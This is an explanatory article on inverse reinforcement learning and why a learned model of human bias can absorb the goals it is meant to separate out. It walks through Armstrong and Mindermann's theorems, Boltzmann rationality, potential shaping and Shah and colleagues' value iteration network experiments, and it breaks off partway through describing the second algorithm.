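# Learned models of human bias that absorb the reward they are meant to explain

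## What does it mean for a bias model to absorb a person's goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their behavior. The idea goes back to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. IRL is appealing because people find it hard to write down their preferences in a form that a machine can optimize, while records of their behavior are plentiful.

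People do not always do what serves their goals. They procrastinate, forget things, misjudge how long a job will take, and choose badly while they are still finding out what they like. Yet IRL usually assumes that the person acts approximately optimally, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one of their examples, the user of a film recommender samples several genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender that treated every early choice as evidence of what the user likes would misjudge that user's taste.

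A system that infers a person's goals from their behavior needs a model of human error. If that model is flexible and learns from the same behavior it is supposed to explain, it can record part of what the person wants as error.

### Rewards, policies and planners

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the number measures how much the person wants it. A *policy* is the rule that describes what the person does in each situation. A *world model* describes a task without its reward: the possible states, the available actions, and how actions lead from one state to another. The *planner* connects all of these. It is the procedure that takes a reward function and a world model and produces a policy. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write this as

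π = D(w, r)

where π is the policy, D the planner, w the world model and r the reward function. All of the person's biases sit inside D. A *bias* here is a systematic departure from choosing what best serves the reward, as opposed to a random slip. Take two walkers who want to reach the same spot on the far side of a dangerous patch of ground. If one of them is overconfident, that walker cuts close to the danger, while an underconfident walker makes a long detour. They have the same reward function and the same world model, and their policies differ because their planners do.

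In IRL, the observer knows w, sees π and solves the equation for r. This would be straightforward if D were known, but it usually isn't. *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the walker knew the opening hours will conclude that the walker wanted a stroll, while one who allows for ignorance will conclude that the walker wanted a drink.

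Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a planner and a reward function that together reproduce the observed policy a *decomposition* of that policy. They also put the need for an assumption in terms of probability. The chance of seeing a policy π if the reward function is R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

a sum over all possible planners p, in which each planner counts in proportion to its prior probability P(p). Without some P(p) the left-hand side has no value, and inference about R cannot start. (With no restriction at all on the planner, they prove, every reward function is compatible with every policy.)

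### Boltzmann rationality

The crudest assumption about the planner is that it is perfect. A single suboptimal action then has probability zero under the person's true reward function, which makes the assumption useless for real data. The usual replacement is *Boltzmann rationality*, also known as noisy rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. With only two options, A and B, the log odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in their values.

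The formula derives from R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues popularized it in IRL from 2008. It remains the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) presents it as the standard model of human decision-making for systems that learn a reward function from people's comparisons. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate list it among the most common models in the field, and add that the true relation between preferences and behavior is much more complex than any of these models.

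Boltzmann rationality treats every departure from the best action as an independent random error, so it handles occasional slips well but repeated deviations poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the commuter just wants to get to the office, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

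Now suppose the observer has to infer the reward function instead of knowing it. If the commuter has a one-in-five chance of taking route A on any day under the true reward function, four such days in a row have a probability of 0.0016. Under a reward function that makes route A attractive enough for an 80% chance, the same four days have a probability of about 0.41. They are 256 times as likely under the second reward function, so the observer mistakes the commuter's habit for a preference. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah compared the Boltzmann account of a systematic mistake to a coin that comes up tails every time the person faces the same situation. That is so improbable that almost any other explanation fits the data better, and the one available to the observer is that the person wanted the result.

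Shah and colleagues give a sharper example of the problem. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. This is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Nobody who knows the student would conclude that they enjoy losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. But noisy rationality cannot correct for the error, because it has no term for the direction of an error. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The first explanation is obviously right because people generally underestimate how long their work will take, and the observer has to know that already.

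### Why learn the planner from data?

One response is to write the relevant bias into the planner by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overweight whatever is immediate. A hyperbolic discounter prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 once the thirtieth day arrives. Other researchers have built planners with short horizons, sensitivity to risk, or a mistaken model of how actions work.

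This helps when the modeler picks the right bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann put the number of specific human biases in the hundreds, not counting forgetfulness and other cognitive limits, and nobody has a complete list. Picking the wrong bias can also do harm. In Shah and colleagues' student example, suppose the observer attributes the student's behavior to hyperbolic discounting instead of the planning fallacy. The observer would then conclude that the student stayed up late writing for the short-term pleasure of it. A system that accepted this conclusion might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

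Learning the planner is appealing because data on behavior is plentiful and neural networks can represent very complicated functions. A network could learn from that data how people turn goals into actions, including whatever biases they have. Shah told Filan that this was roughly the thought behind the 2019 paper, which tested the idea on simulated people.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has nothing left to learn about the person's behavior but still has to find some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano judged that problem wide open.

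Christiano argued that a perfectly accurate model of a human expert is enough to match the expert but not to do better. To do better, a system has to know which parts of the person's behavior to keep and which to discard, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to tell them apart. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he wrote, "it's the main affair." Machine learning researchers ordinarily rank models by how accurately they predict, but a model can predict a decision accurately without separating its good parts from its bad ones. He allowed that a simple error model can be enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one point to another, but doubted that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

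Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a model that gets the person's goal wrong can predict more accurately than one that gets it right. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the task serves the goal would drop its accuracy below 99%.

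### Cake and salad

The smallest version of the problem needs one choice and two numbers. Suppose a person who can have either cake or salad takes the cake 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is 1.0. Fix β at 1, which just sets the unit in which rewards come, and add a term for bias:

log-odds of cake = reward difference + bias

The reward difference is how much more the person wants cake than salad. The bias is any pull toward cake that does not reflect what the person wants. For example, the cake may be at eye level, or its pleasure may be immediate while the benefit of salad is years away. The data fix the sum of the two numbers at 1.0 but do not determine how much of it is reward difference and how much is bias.

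| Reward difference | Bias | Predicted share of cake | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | Serve cake |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | Treat the two as equal and let price or convenience decide |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | Serve salad, and perhaps keep the cake out of sight |

The choices do rule out some totals. A total of 2.0 would predict cake about 88% of the time, and a hundred meals would be strong evidence against that. Observing more meals makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't show how the total is split between reward and bias.

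Suppose salad has a value of 0 and a person eats cake at 73% of meals. If they really prefer salad by 1, cake is worth −1 and they average −0.73 per meal. An assistant that always serves salad raises this average to 0, and that improvement is the reason for modeling bias. But if they really prefer cake by 1, they average +0.73 without help, and the same assistant leaves them worse off by lowering this to 0. The *regret*, the value lost under the true reward function by acting on the inferred one, is then 1 per meal, because always serving cake would have averaged +1.

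Common sense does not settle which row is right. Shah also used cake as an example in the interview, saying that a system that watches someone eat cake should not conclude that the person cares nothing about health, since a short-term bias might explain the choice. Filan objected that a person can care about a long life and still like some cake now and then, and Shah granted the point. Both readings are sensible, and observed behavior cannot supply the premise needed to decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise about what counts as a goal or a mistake a *normative assumption*.

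### Absorption and its mirror image

*Absorption* happens when the learned planner encodes part of what the person wants, so that this part is missing or distorted in the inferred reward function. Suppose the person in the example likes cake, with a true reward difference of 1 and no bias. If a learner returns reward 0 and bias 1, its bias term has absorbed the whole preference. If it returns reward −1 and bias 2, the bias term has absorbed so much that the inferred preference has changed sign. Both results predict the person's choices as well as the true values do.

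Gradient descent, a standard training procedure, can cause this. If it starts with both numbers at zero and adjusts them at the same rate, they rise together, because each has the same effect on the prediction. The fit stops improving when the reward and the bias both reach 0.5, so half of the person's liking for cake counts as error. This split depends on the starting point and the step sizes.

Inspecting the fitted model alone does not reveal absorption either, because absorption is a mismatch between the model and the person. A fit with reward 0 and bias 1 is wrong if the person likes cake, but exactly right if the person is indifferent to cake and takes whatever is at eye level.

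The opposite error occurs when the planner is too rigid. If the bias is fixed at zero, the 73% implies a reward difference of 1 in favor of cake. But if the person actually prefers salad by 1 and temptation adds a pull of 2 toward cake, the model has put the person's error into the reward function, and the assistant will serve cake indefinitely.

Evans and colleagues show this with a simulated diner who, in three episodes, ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. A model that allows for temptation instead favors the conclusion that the diner prefers the cafe, but with a probability of only 0.59. That probability rises as the model's prior makes large random errors less likely.

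In a starker example, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and procrastinates until the last possible day. A fully rational agent would do the task at once or never, so a model that allows only for random noise takes each day of waiting as evidence that she does not want it done. After six days, this model is very confident that the task is worth less to Alice than the effort. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of that.

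A rigid planner's failure can be detected when behavior has enough structure. When Alice finally does the work, the noise-only model can fit her whole record only by assuming a great deal of randomness, which an analyst might notice. A flexible planner that has absorbed a goal gives no such sign, because it is flexible enough to fit her behavior. Making the planner more flexible keeps errors out of the reward function but also lets the planner absorb goals.

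Researchers have tried to solve this problem in three main ways. In calibration, they learn the planner on tasks where they assume they know the person's reward function, then hold the planner fixed while inferring rewards in other tasks. In sharing, they fit a single planner to the person's behavior across many tasks with different rewards, which makes it harder for the planner to encode what the person wants in any one task. The third way is to use priors and capacity limits to keep the bias model simple, small or close to optimal, in the hope that it can then represent the person's mistakes but not the person's goals.

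## Why can behavior alone not separate goals from biases?

Each of these remedies adds an assumption to the record of what a person does. In the cake example, which involved a single choice between two dishes, that record fixed only the sum of reward and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record doesn't separate the two. Their observer, like the one Christiano imagined, already knows what the person would do in every situation, and it also has an exact world model.

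The policies here are deterministic, meaning the person always does the same thing in the same state. This keeps the mathematics simple. The reward functions assign numbers between −1 and 1.

### Every reward function fits the behavior

Write p(R) for the policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R. The pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the observed policy π, or *compatible* with it, if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts:

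1. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R satisfies p(R) = π.

To prove part 1, let p be the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. Part 2 only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π.

Observed behavior therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It can rule out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise, where the behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

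The planner in this proof assumes that a person acts the same way whatever they want. Nobody would seriously propose this, but the planner's predictions are perfect, so the observer needs a reason other than predictive accuracy to reject it.

### Degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions that work for any policy. A small example is a person whose life has three states with two actions in each. She eats cake instead of salad at lunch, goes for a walk instead of watching television in the evening, and looks at her phone instead of going to sleep at bedtime. Only the immediate reward of each action matters.

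A sensible reading might be that she likes cake, likes walking and would rather sleep, but can't resist a phone within reach. The table compares this reading with the three degenerate ones. The last row negates both the planner and the reward of the sensible reading. A negated planner flips the sign of every reward and then does what the original planner would do.

| Decomposition | Planner | Reward for cake, walk, phone | Reward for salad, television, sleep |
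|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the action with the higher reward, but always picks up a phone within reach | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Indifferent | Returns "cake, walk, phone" for every reward function | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
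| Negated sensible | Flips the sign of every reward, then acts like the sensible planner | −0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5 |

All five rows produce the same choices of cake, walk and phone, but they would lead an assistant to treat her differently. An assistant using the sensible row would leave her lunches and walks alone and charge the phone in another room. The indifferent row would give it no reason to do anything. Using the greedy row, it would supply cake, walks and late-night scrolling for the rest of her life. Using the anti-greedy row, it would take all three away, which coincidentally agrees with the sensible row about the phone at bedtime. Using the negated sensible row, it would feed her salad, keep her in front of the television and stop her from sleeping, which is the worst life available to her by the sensible row's standard.

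The indifferent pair is the extreme case of absorption, because the planner accounts for all of the behavior and the reward function is empty. In the greedy pair, every mistake counts as a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the degenerate pairs also give trivial accounts of bias. If bias is the reward a person loses by not acting optimally, she loses nothing under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the maximum at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

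### The regret bound

If the reward function could be anything, no cautious policy lets an assistant do tolerably well under every possibility. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for an agent that observes only a corrupted version of its reward and knows nothing about the corruption. In their example, a robot whose reward for showering may be corrupt can't play safe by baking cakes instead, since the cake reward might be the corrupt one. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to IRL by treating a biased person's behavior as a corrupted version of optimal behavior.

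Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π collects under R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could collect. The regret of π is

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

and for every policy π that the assistant might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward function.

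The proof compares a reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m, so that M − m is the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant's policy collects V under R. If R is the true reward function, the assistant's regret is M − V. If −R is the true reward function, the best possible total is −m and the assistant collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

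Suppose that cake is worth +1 and salad −1, or the other way round. Compared with the best choice, an assistant that always serves cake loses either nothing or 2 per meal. One that alternates loses an average of 1 per meal in both cases, and no policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem about the proportion of value lost. If the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough, every policy forfeits at least half of the attainable value under at least one of them, because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its inverse.

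The bound is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, so it doesn't estimate how badly an assistant would do with an ordinary person. It is also less original than the rest of the paper. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer thought the bound added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues and advised more emphasis on the simplicity result.

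### What stays ambiguous when the observer knows the planner

IRL researchers knew long before this paper that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. The ambiguities they knew about arise even when the observer knows the planner exactly, but they are much less serious.

One ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, a perfect planner behaves the same. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves its behavior unchanged in a task that never ends. Neither change affects which outcomes the person prefers, so an assistant can ignore both. For a Boltzmann-rational person, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the rationality parameter β, so behavior determines only the product of β and the rewards.

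*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward function to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The new reward function leads to exactly the same behavior. Along any path, the amount that Φ adds on entering a state cancels against the amount that it subtracts on the following step, so the total changes only by Φ of the starting state. The person can't affect that number by any choice.

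For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 10 at the office and 0 at home. The shaping terms are +9 for commuting in, −1 for each further step at the office, −10 for going home, and 0 for staying at home. Someone who commutes in and goes straight back gains 9 and then loses 10, which the discount reduces to 9. Someone who stays at the office forever gains 9 and then loses 1 at every step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. The shaping terms make the person seem to love commuting in and hate going home, but every plan that starts at home has the same total reward as before.

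Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor, two reward functions give the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Shaping leaves the policy unchanged because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between those values. Kang credits the converse, that two reward functions giving the same policy can differ only by a shaping term, to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics and to Cao and colleagues (2021) in machine learning.

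Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With three states and two actions, the reward function has six unknown numbers. The policy supplies three, one free probability per state, and Φ accounts for the other three.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that shaping becomes a practical problem when the world changes. Suppose a rail strike means that setting out for the office now leaves the person at home. The shaped reward function still gives a reward of 9 for each attempt, so an assistant that relied on it would send the person to the station every morning even though no trains were running.

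Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeler supplies. Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right. A model with an anchor can fit any behavior that a model without one can, so a wrong anchor doesn't worsen the fit. But it does make the inferred rewards wrong, and it may make predictions about new circumstances wrong too.

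Both works also take the planner as given by assuming that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. Rawat and Rust note that economists commonly also assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct and that the discount factor is known. Under these assumptions, shaping leaves one unknown number per state and never changes how policies rank in the observed world. If the planner is unknown, the negated decomposition is also possible, and it reverses the ranking. Observing the person in two environments with sufficiently different transitions removes the shaping ambiguity, but observing more tasks may not help when the planner is unknown.

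### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Computer scientists call results like Theorem 1 *no free lunch theorems*, and they usually get around them by preferring simple hypotheses. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but 10 is the natural guess because the rule behind it is short. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that this preference, known as Occam's razor, won't favor a sensible account of a person over a degenerate one.

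They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a million random digits require a program about as long as the digits themselves. Under the corresponding prior, each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

The argument runs in three steps.

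1. Any compatible pair yields the policy in one operation, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. The policy yields each degenerate pair in a few short operations. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that ignores its input and runs the policy, then append a reward function that is zero everywhere. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that returns 1 if the action is the one the policy takes and 0 otherwise, then append a planner that picks the largest number. For the anti-greedy pair, negate both parts of the greedy one.
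3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behavior.

The size of "slightly" depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if these conversions, together with negating a pair, never add more than c bits. In most ordinary languages each conversion takes little code, and picking the largest number needs only a loop and a comparison. For a c-reasonable language, they prove that all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the minimum complexity among compatible pairs (Proposition 7), and that any compatible pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c bits (Proposition 8). Proposition 8 follows because negating twice gives back the original, so either pair can be produced from the other with at most c extra bits.

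But a difference of c bits can matter a great deal. Suppose c is 200 and the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits. By Proposition 7, the indifferent pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. If the sensible pair were the simplest, it could still be up to 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the indifferent pair under the prior, and Occam's razor would have worked. To conclude that Occam's razor fails, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be much more complex than the minimum. They argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but do not prove it.

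The negated pair depends less on the conjecture. An engineer can describe the same person with rewards that she maximizes or with penalties that she minimizes. The two programs have almost the same length, and their length doesn't determine whether a number stands for something she wants or wants to avoid. If the flip adds three bits, the prior favors one reading over its exact opposite by only eight to one, and the favored reading could be wrong.

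### Is the sensible decomposition really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about what is rational. They can't define the term formally, because doing so would come close to solving the problem. They therefore call their arguments for the conjecture mostly qualitative.

Separating a person's goals from their biases requires a lot of detail. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to get the size of every such effect right, in every state and for the particular person.

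This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. The policy already contains how much a person's bids shift with an irrelevant number, because that shift is part of the person's behavior. Every compatible pair, including the degenerate ones, therefore has to encode it. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this and turn to the judgment that the shift is a mistake, which the policy does not contain. A sensible decomposition has to distinguish the shift from paying more for better chocolate, which is not a mistake.

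They argue that such judgments depend on who makes them. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. When asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choice under risk, people disagreed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. Any particular decomposition therefore includes information about the person who made it, beyond what the policy contains.

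That might be only a small amount of information, though. Picking one decomposition out of a thousand equally good candidates takes only ten bits. If each of 300 biases required one yes-or-no judgment about whether it is a mistake, specifying all the judgments would take 300 bits, which may or may not exceed the c of a given language. The conjecture becomes much stronger if the judgments vary from state to state and follow no short rule.

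This claim would be false if the shortest program for a person's behavior happened to use the sensible decomposition. A brain might work by passing a compact set of goals through a compact set of heuristics. The shortest program would then consist of those goals and heuristics, so the sensible pair would need no extra code, while the degenerate pairs would need additional code on top of the same program. Nobody has ruled this out. But a short program reflects how the brain produces behavior, while "sensible" refers to how people judge it, and the two may separate goals from biases differently. For example, a habit might be a single mechanism that people count as a preference in one setting and a weakness in another.

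Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple route from behavior to preferences for a very long time without finding one that others accept. They call this indicative rather than a proof, which seems fair. Their submitted version stated the complexity of the sensible pair as a formal assumption, and a NeurIPS reviewer objected that the assumption lacked support and that the constants could be large. The reviewer found their reply convincing, but the published paper still offers only a conjecture.

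### Other objections to the simplicity result

Complexity depends on the language, and the choice of language can reverse the result. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the single character "0" encodes the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. How to define a reasonable language is an old open problem. But this dependence is little help in inferring goals, because designing such a language would require already knowing the sensible pair and writing it into the prior.

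Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones would not fix the prior, because a single surviving degenerate pair is enough to defeat it. Such a penalty might exclude the greedy planner, which runs the whole policy once for each available action and so does about 100 times the necessary work when there are 100 actions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program length and one that adds only its logarithm. Neither excludes the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also survive under the additional assumption that the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then recognize a policy wrapped up as a reward and simply run it.

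Limiting the complexity of only one part also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard cases but not mixtures of them. In the three-state example, the planner could store the choice of cake and ignore reward at lunch, while the reward function assigned reward to whatever she does in the evening and at bedtime.

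Any scientific theory has a contrived alternative that makes the same predictions, and scientists use Occam's razor anyway, so one objection is that the argument proves too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, replies that this ambiguity is harmless in physics but not when inferring preferences. It gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could ever favor Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer could use either and get the same results. An AI that maximizes one reward function, however, will act very differently from an AI that maximizes another, even if both functions explain past behavior equally well. A reader of the post suggested that an AI might conclude that a person's coffee drinking is a mistake and that they would rather do without it.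 It could equally conclude that not trying heroin is the mistake, because the person would want more of it after the first dose. With a suitable model of irrationality, either conclusion fits everything the person has done.

### Does it matter in practice?

No one can train a system with a Kolmogorov prior, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The simplicity result therefore does not predict the outcome of any particular training run. It does show that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to pick out a person's goals. Theorem 1 does apply in practice, because it does not use a prior. If a system learns both the planner and the reward function from behavior alone, something other than fit to that behavior has to determine which pair it learns.

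Ordinary methods also produce something similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust describe a "trivial estimator" that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In the cake example, cake gets a reward of −0.31 and salad −1.31, and the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 recovers the 73% and 27%. The estimator fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the estimated reward differs from the true one only by a shaping term, which does no harm until the world changes. But if the person has systematic biases, the estimator records each of them as something the person wants.

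Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that plain imitation implicitly learns this kind of reward function. Fitting a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to running a standard form of IRL in which every candidate reward function is a constant multiple of such log probabilities. The resulting reward function contains no information beyond the imitated policy, so it doesn't help an agent do better than the demonstrator.

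Another NeurIPS reviewer defended existing methods on related grounds, arguing that they don't guarantee the true reward function but perform well enough and come with some guarantees of their own. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of supports this. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers mostly want to reach their destination by a good route, so a rough assumption about the planner works fairly well in this case. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL can work well on well-specified problems like this.

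When the planner is a flexible network trained on the same behavior as the reward, the planner and reward that the system learns depend on where training starts, which functions the network learns easily and what penalties the designer adds.

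## What happens when a neural network learns the planner and the reward together?

Shah and colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper by fitting a neural network planner to the behavior of simulated people whose true reward functions they knew, then measuring how good the inferred rewards were. They did not expect fitting alone to work, because any reward function can fit any behavior, so they tried two different extra assumptions. The system inferred fairly good rewards under either assumption. Without either, its predictions of the simulated people's actions were the most accurate in the study, but its inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

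### A neural network that plans

The planner in the study was a *value iteration network* (VIN), an architecture from Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*. Value iteration is a standard algorithm for finding the best policy when the rewards and transitions are known. It keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state s, and improves the estimate by repeating two steps:

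Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The first step updates the value of each action, and the second keeps the value of the best one. Suppose that entering a goal square gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, that γ is 0.9, and that every V starts at zero. After one round, the squares next to the goal have a value of 10. Each later round extends the values outward by one square, so squares two moves away have a value of 9 after the second round, and those three moves away have 8.1 after the third.

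Tamar and colleagues observed that, on a grid, each round of value iteration has the same form as a pair of layers in an image-recognition network. The first is a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over a map and computes a weighted sum of the nearby numbers at every square. This performs the first step of the round if there is one filter per action and the weights correspond to discounted transition probabilities. A max-pooling layer performs the second step by keeping the largest number across the actions. Repeating the pair K times performs K rounds. Since the result is an ordinary neural network, gradient descent can adjust the filter weights to fit data.

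Those adjustable weights can represent biases. For example, a filter that puts too much weight on the intended square produces an overconfident planner, which underestimates the chance of slipping.

A VIN also has layers before the first round that convert the input into an internal map of rewards. Tamar and colleagues did not require this map to match the task's true rewards, as long as planning on it led to useful behavior. Shah and colleagues fed candidate reward functions into these layers, and added a convolutional layer there because it helped the network learn to plan optimally. But these layers also give the planner a simple way to reinterpret its input. If they multiply every number by −1, the network will avoid whatever the inferred reward function rates most highly.

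### Why joint training does not keep goals out of the planner

Write θ for the network's weights and f(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. Shah and colleagues measured the fit by the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one state is

L = −Σₐ π(a | s) log f(a | s)

This is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal those of the demonstrator, the simulated person whose policy is π. The total loss adds up the losses from every task. They used three operations, which all reduce this same loss:

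- **Train the planner:** hold the reward functions fixed and adjust θ.
- **Train the reward:** hold θ fixed and adjust the reward function of each task.
- **Train jointly:** adjust θ and the reward functions at the same time.

The gradients show why joint training on its own is a problem. The network computes a score z for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of action a is f(a | s) − π(a | s), which is how much the network overestimates that action's probability. The chain rule then gives

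∂L/∂r = Σ (f − π) ∂z/∂r

∂L/∂θ = Σ (f − π) ∂z/∂θ

The same prediction error drives both updates. If the network underestimates how often someone takes the cake, gradient descent changes both the reward function and the planner to raise the cake's score, making the larger change to whichever affects the score more. Neither update formula contains the true reward function or a term that distinguishes goals from biases. Once the error reaches zero, both gradients are zero and training stops, regardless of the split between planner and reward.

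In a model with two learned numbers, m and r, the starting point determines the outcome. Let the log-odds of choosing cake be m × r, where r is the reward difference and m stands in for the planner. At m = 1 the person is Boltzmann-rational, and at m = −1 the person tends to pick whichever dish they like less. If the person takes the cake 73% of the time, m × r must equal 1, which is true of both m = r = 1 and m = r = −1. Gradient descent with small steps never changes the sign of m + r, so it ends with both numbers close to 1 if it starts from m = 0.2 and r = −0.1, but close to −1 if it starts from m = −0.2 and r = 0.1. In the second case, the learned reward implies that the person dislikes cake. If the starting values are random, the two outcomes are equally likely.

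Shah and colleagues added a penalty on the planner's weights, equal to 0.0001 times the sum of their squares, but did not penalize the rewards. A weight of m and a weight of −m receive the same penalty, so it does not favor planners that seek reward over planners that avoid it.

### Two algorithms

Both algorithms assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so a single network can be used for all of them. Each algorithm also makes one additional assumption.

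Algorithm 1 is a form of calibration, so it assumes that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then freezes the planner and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.

Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It has four steps:

1. Generate random tasks with random rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
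2. Train the planner to imitate these optimal policies.
3. Hold that planner fixed and train the rewards on the person's behavior, as a first guess.
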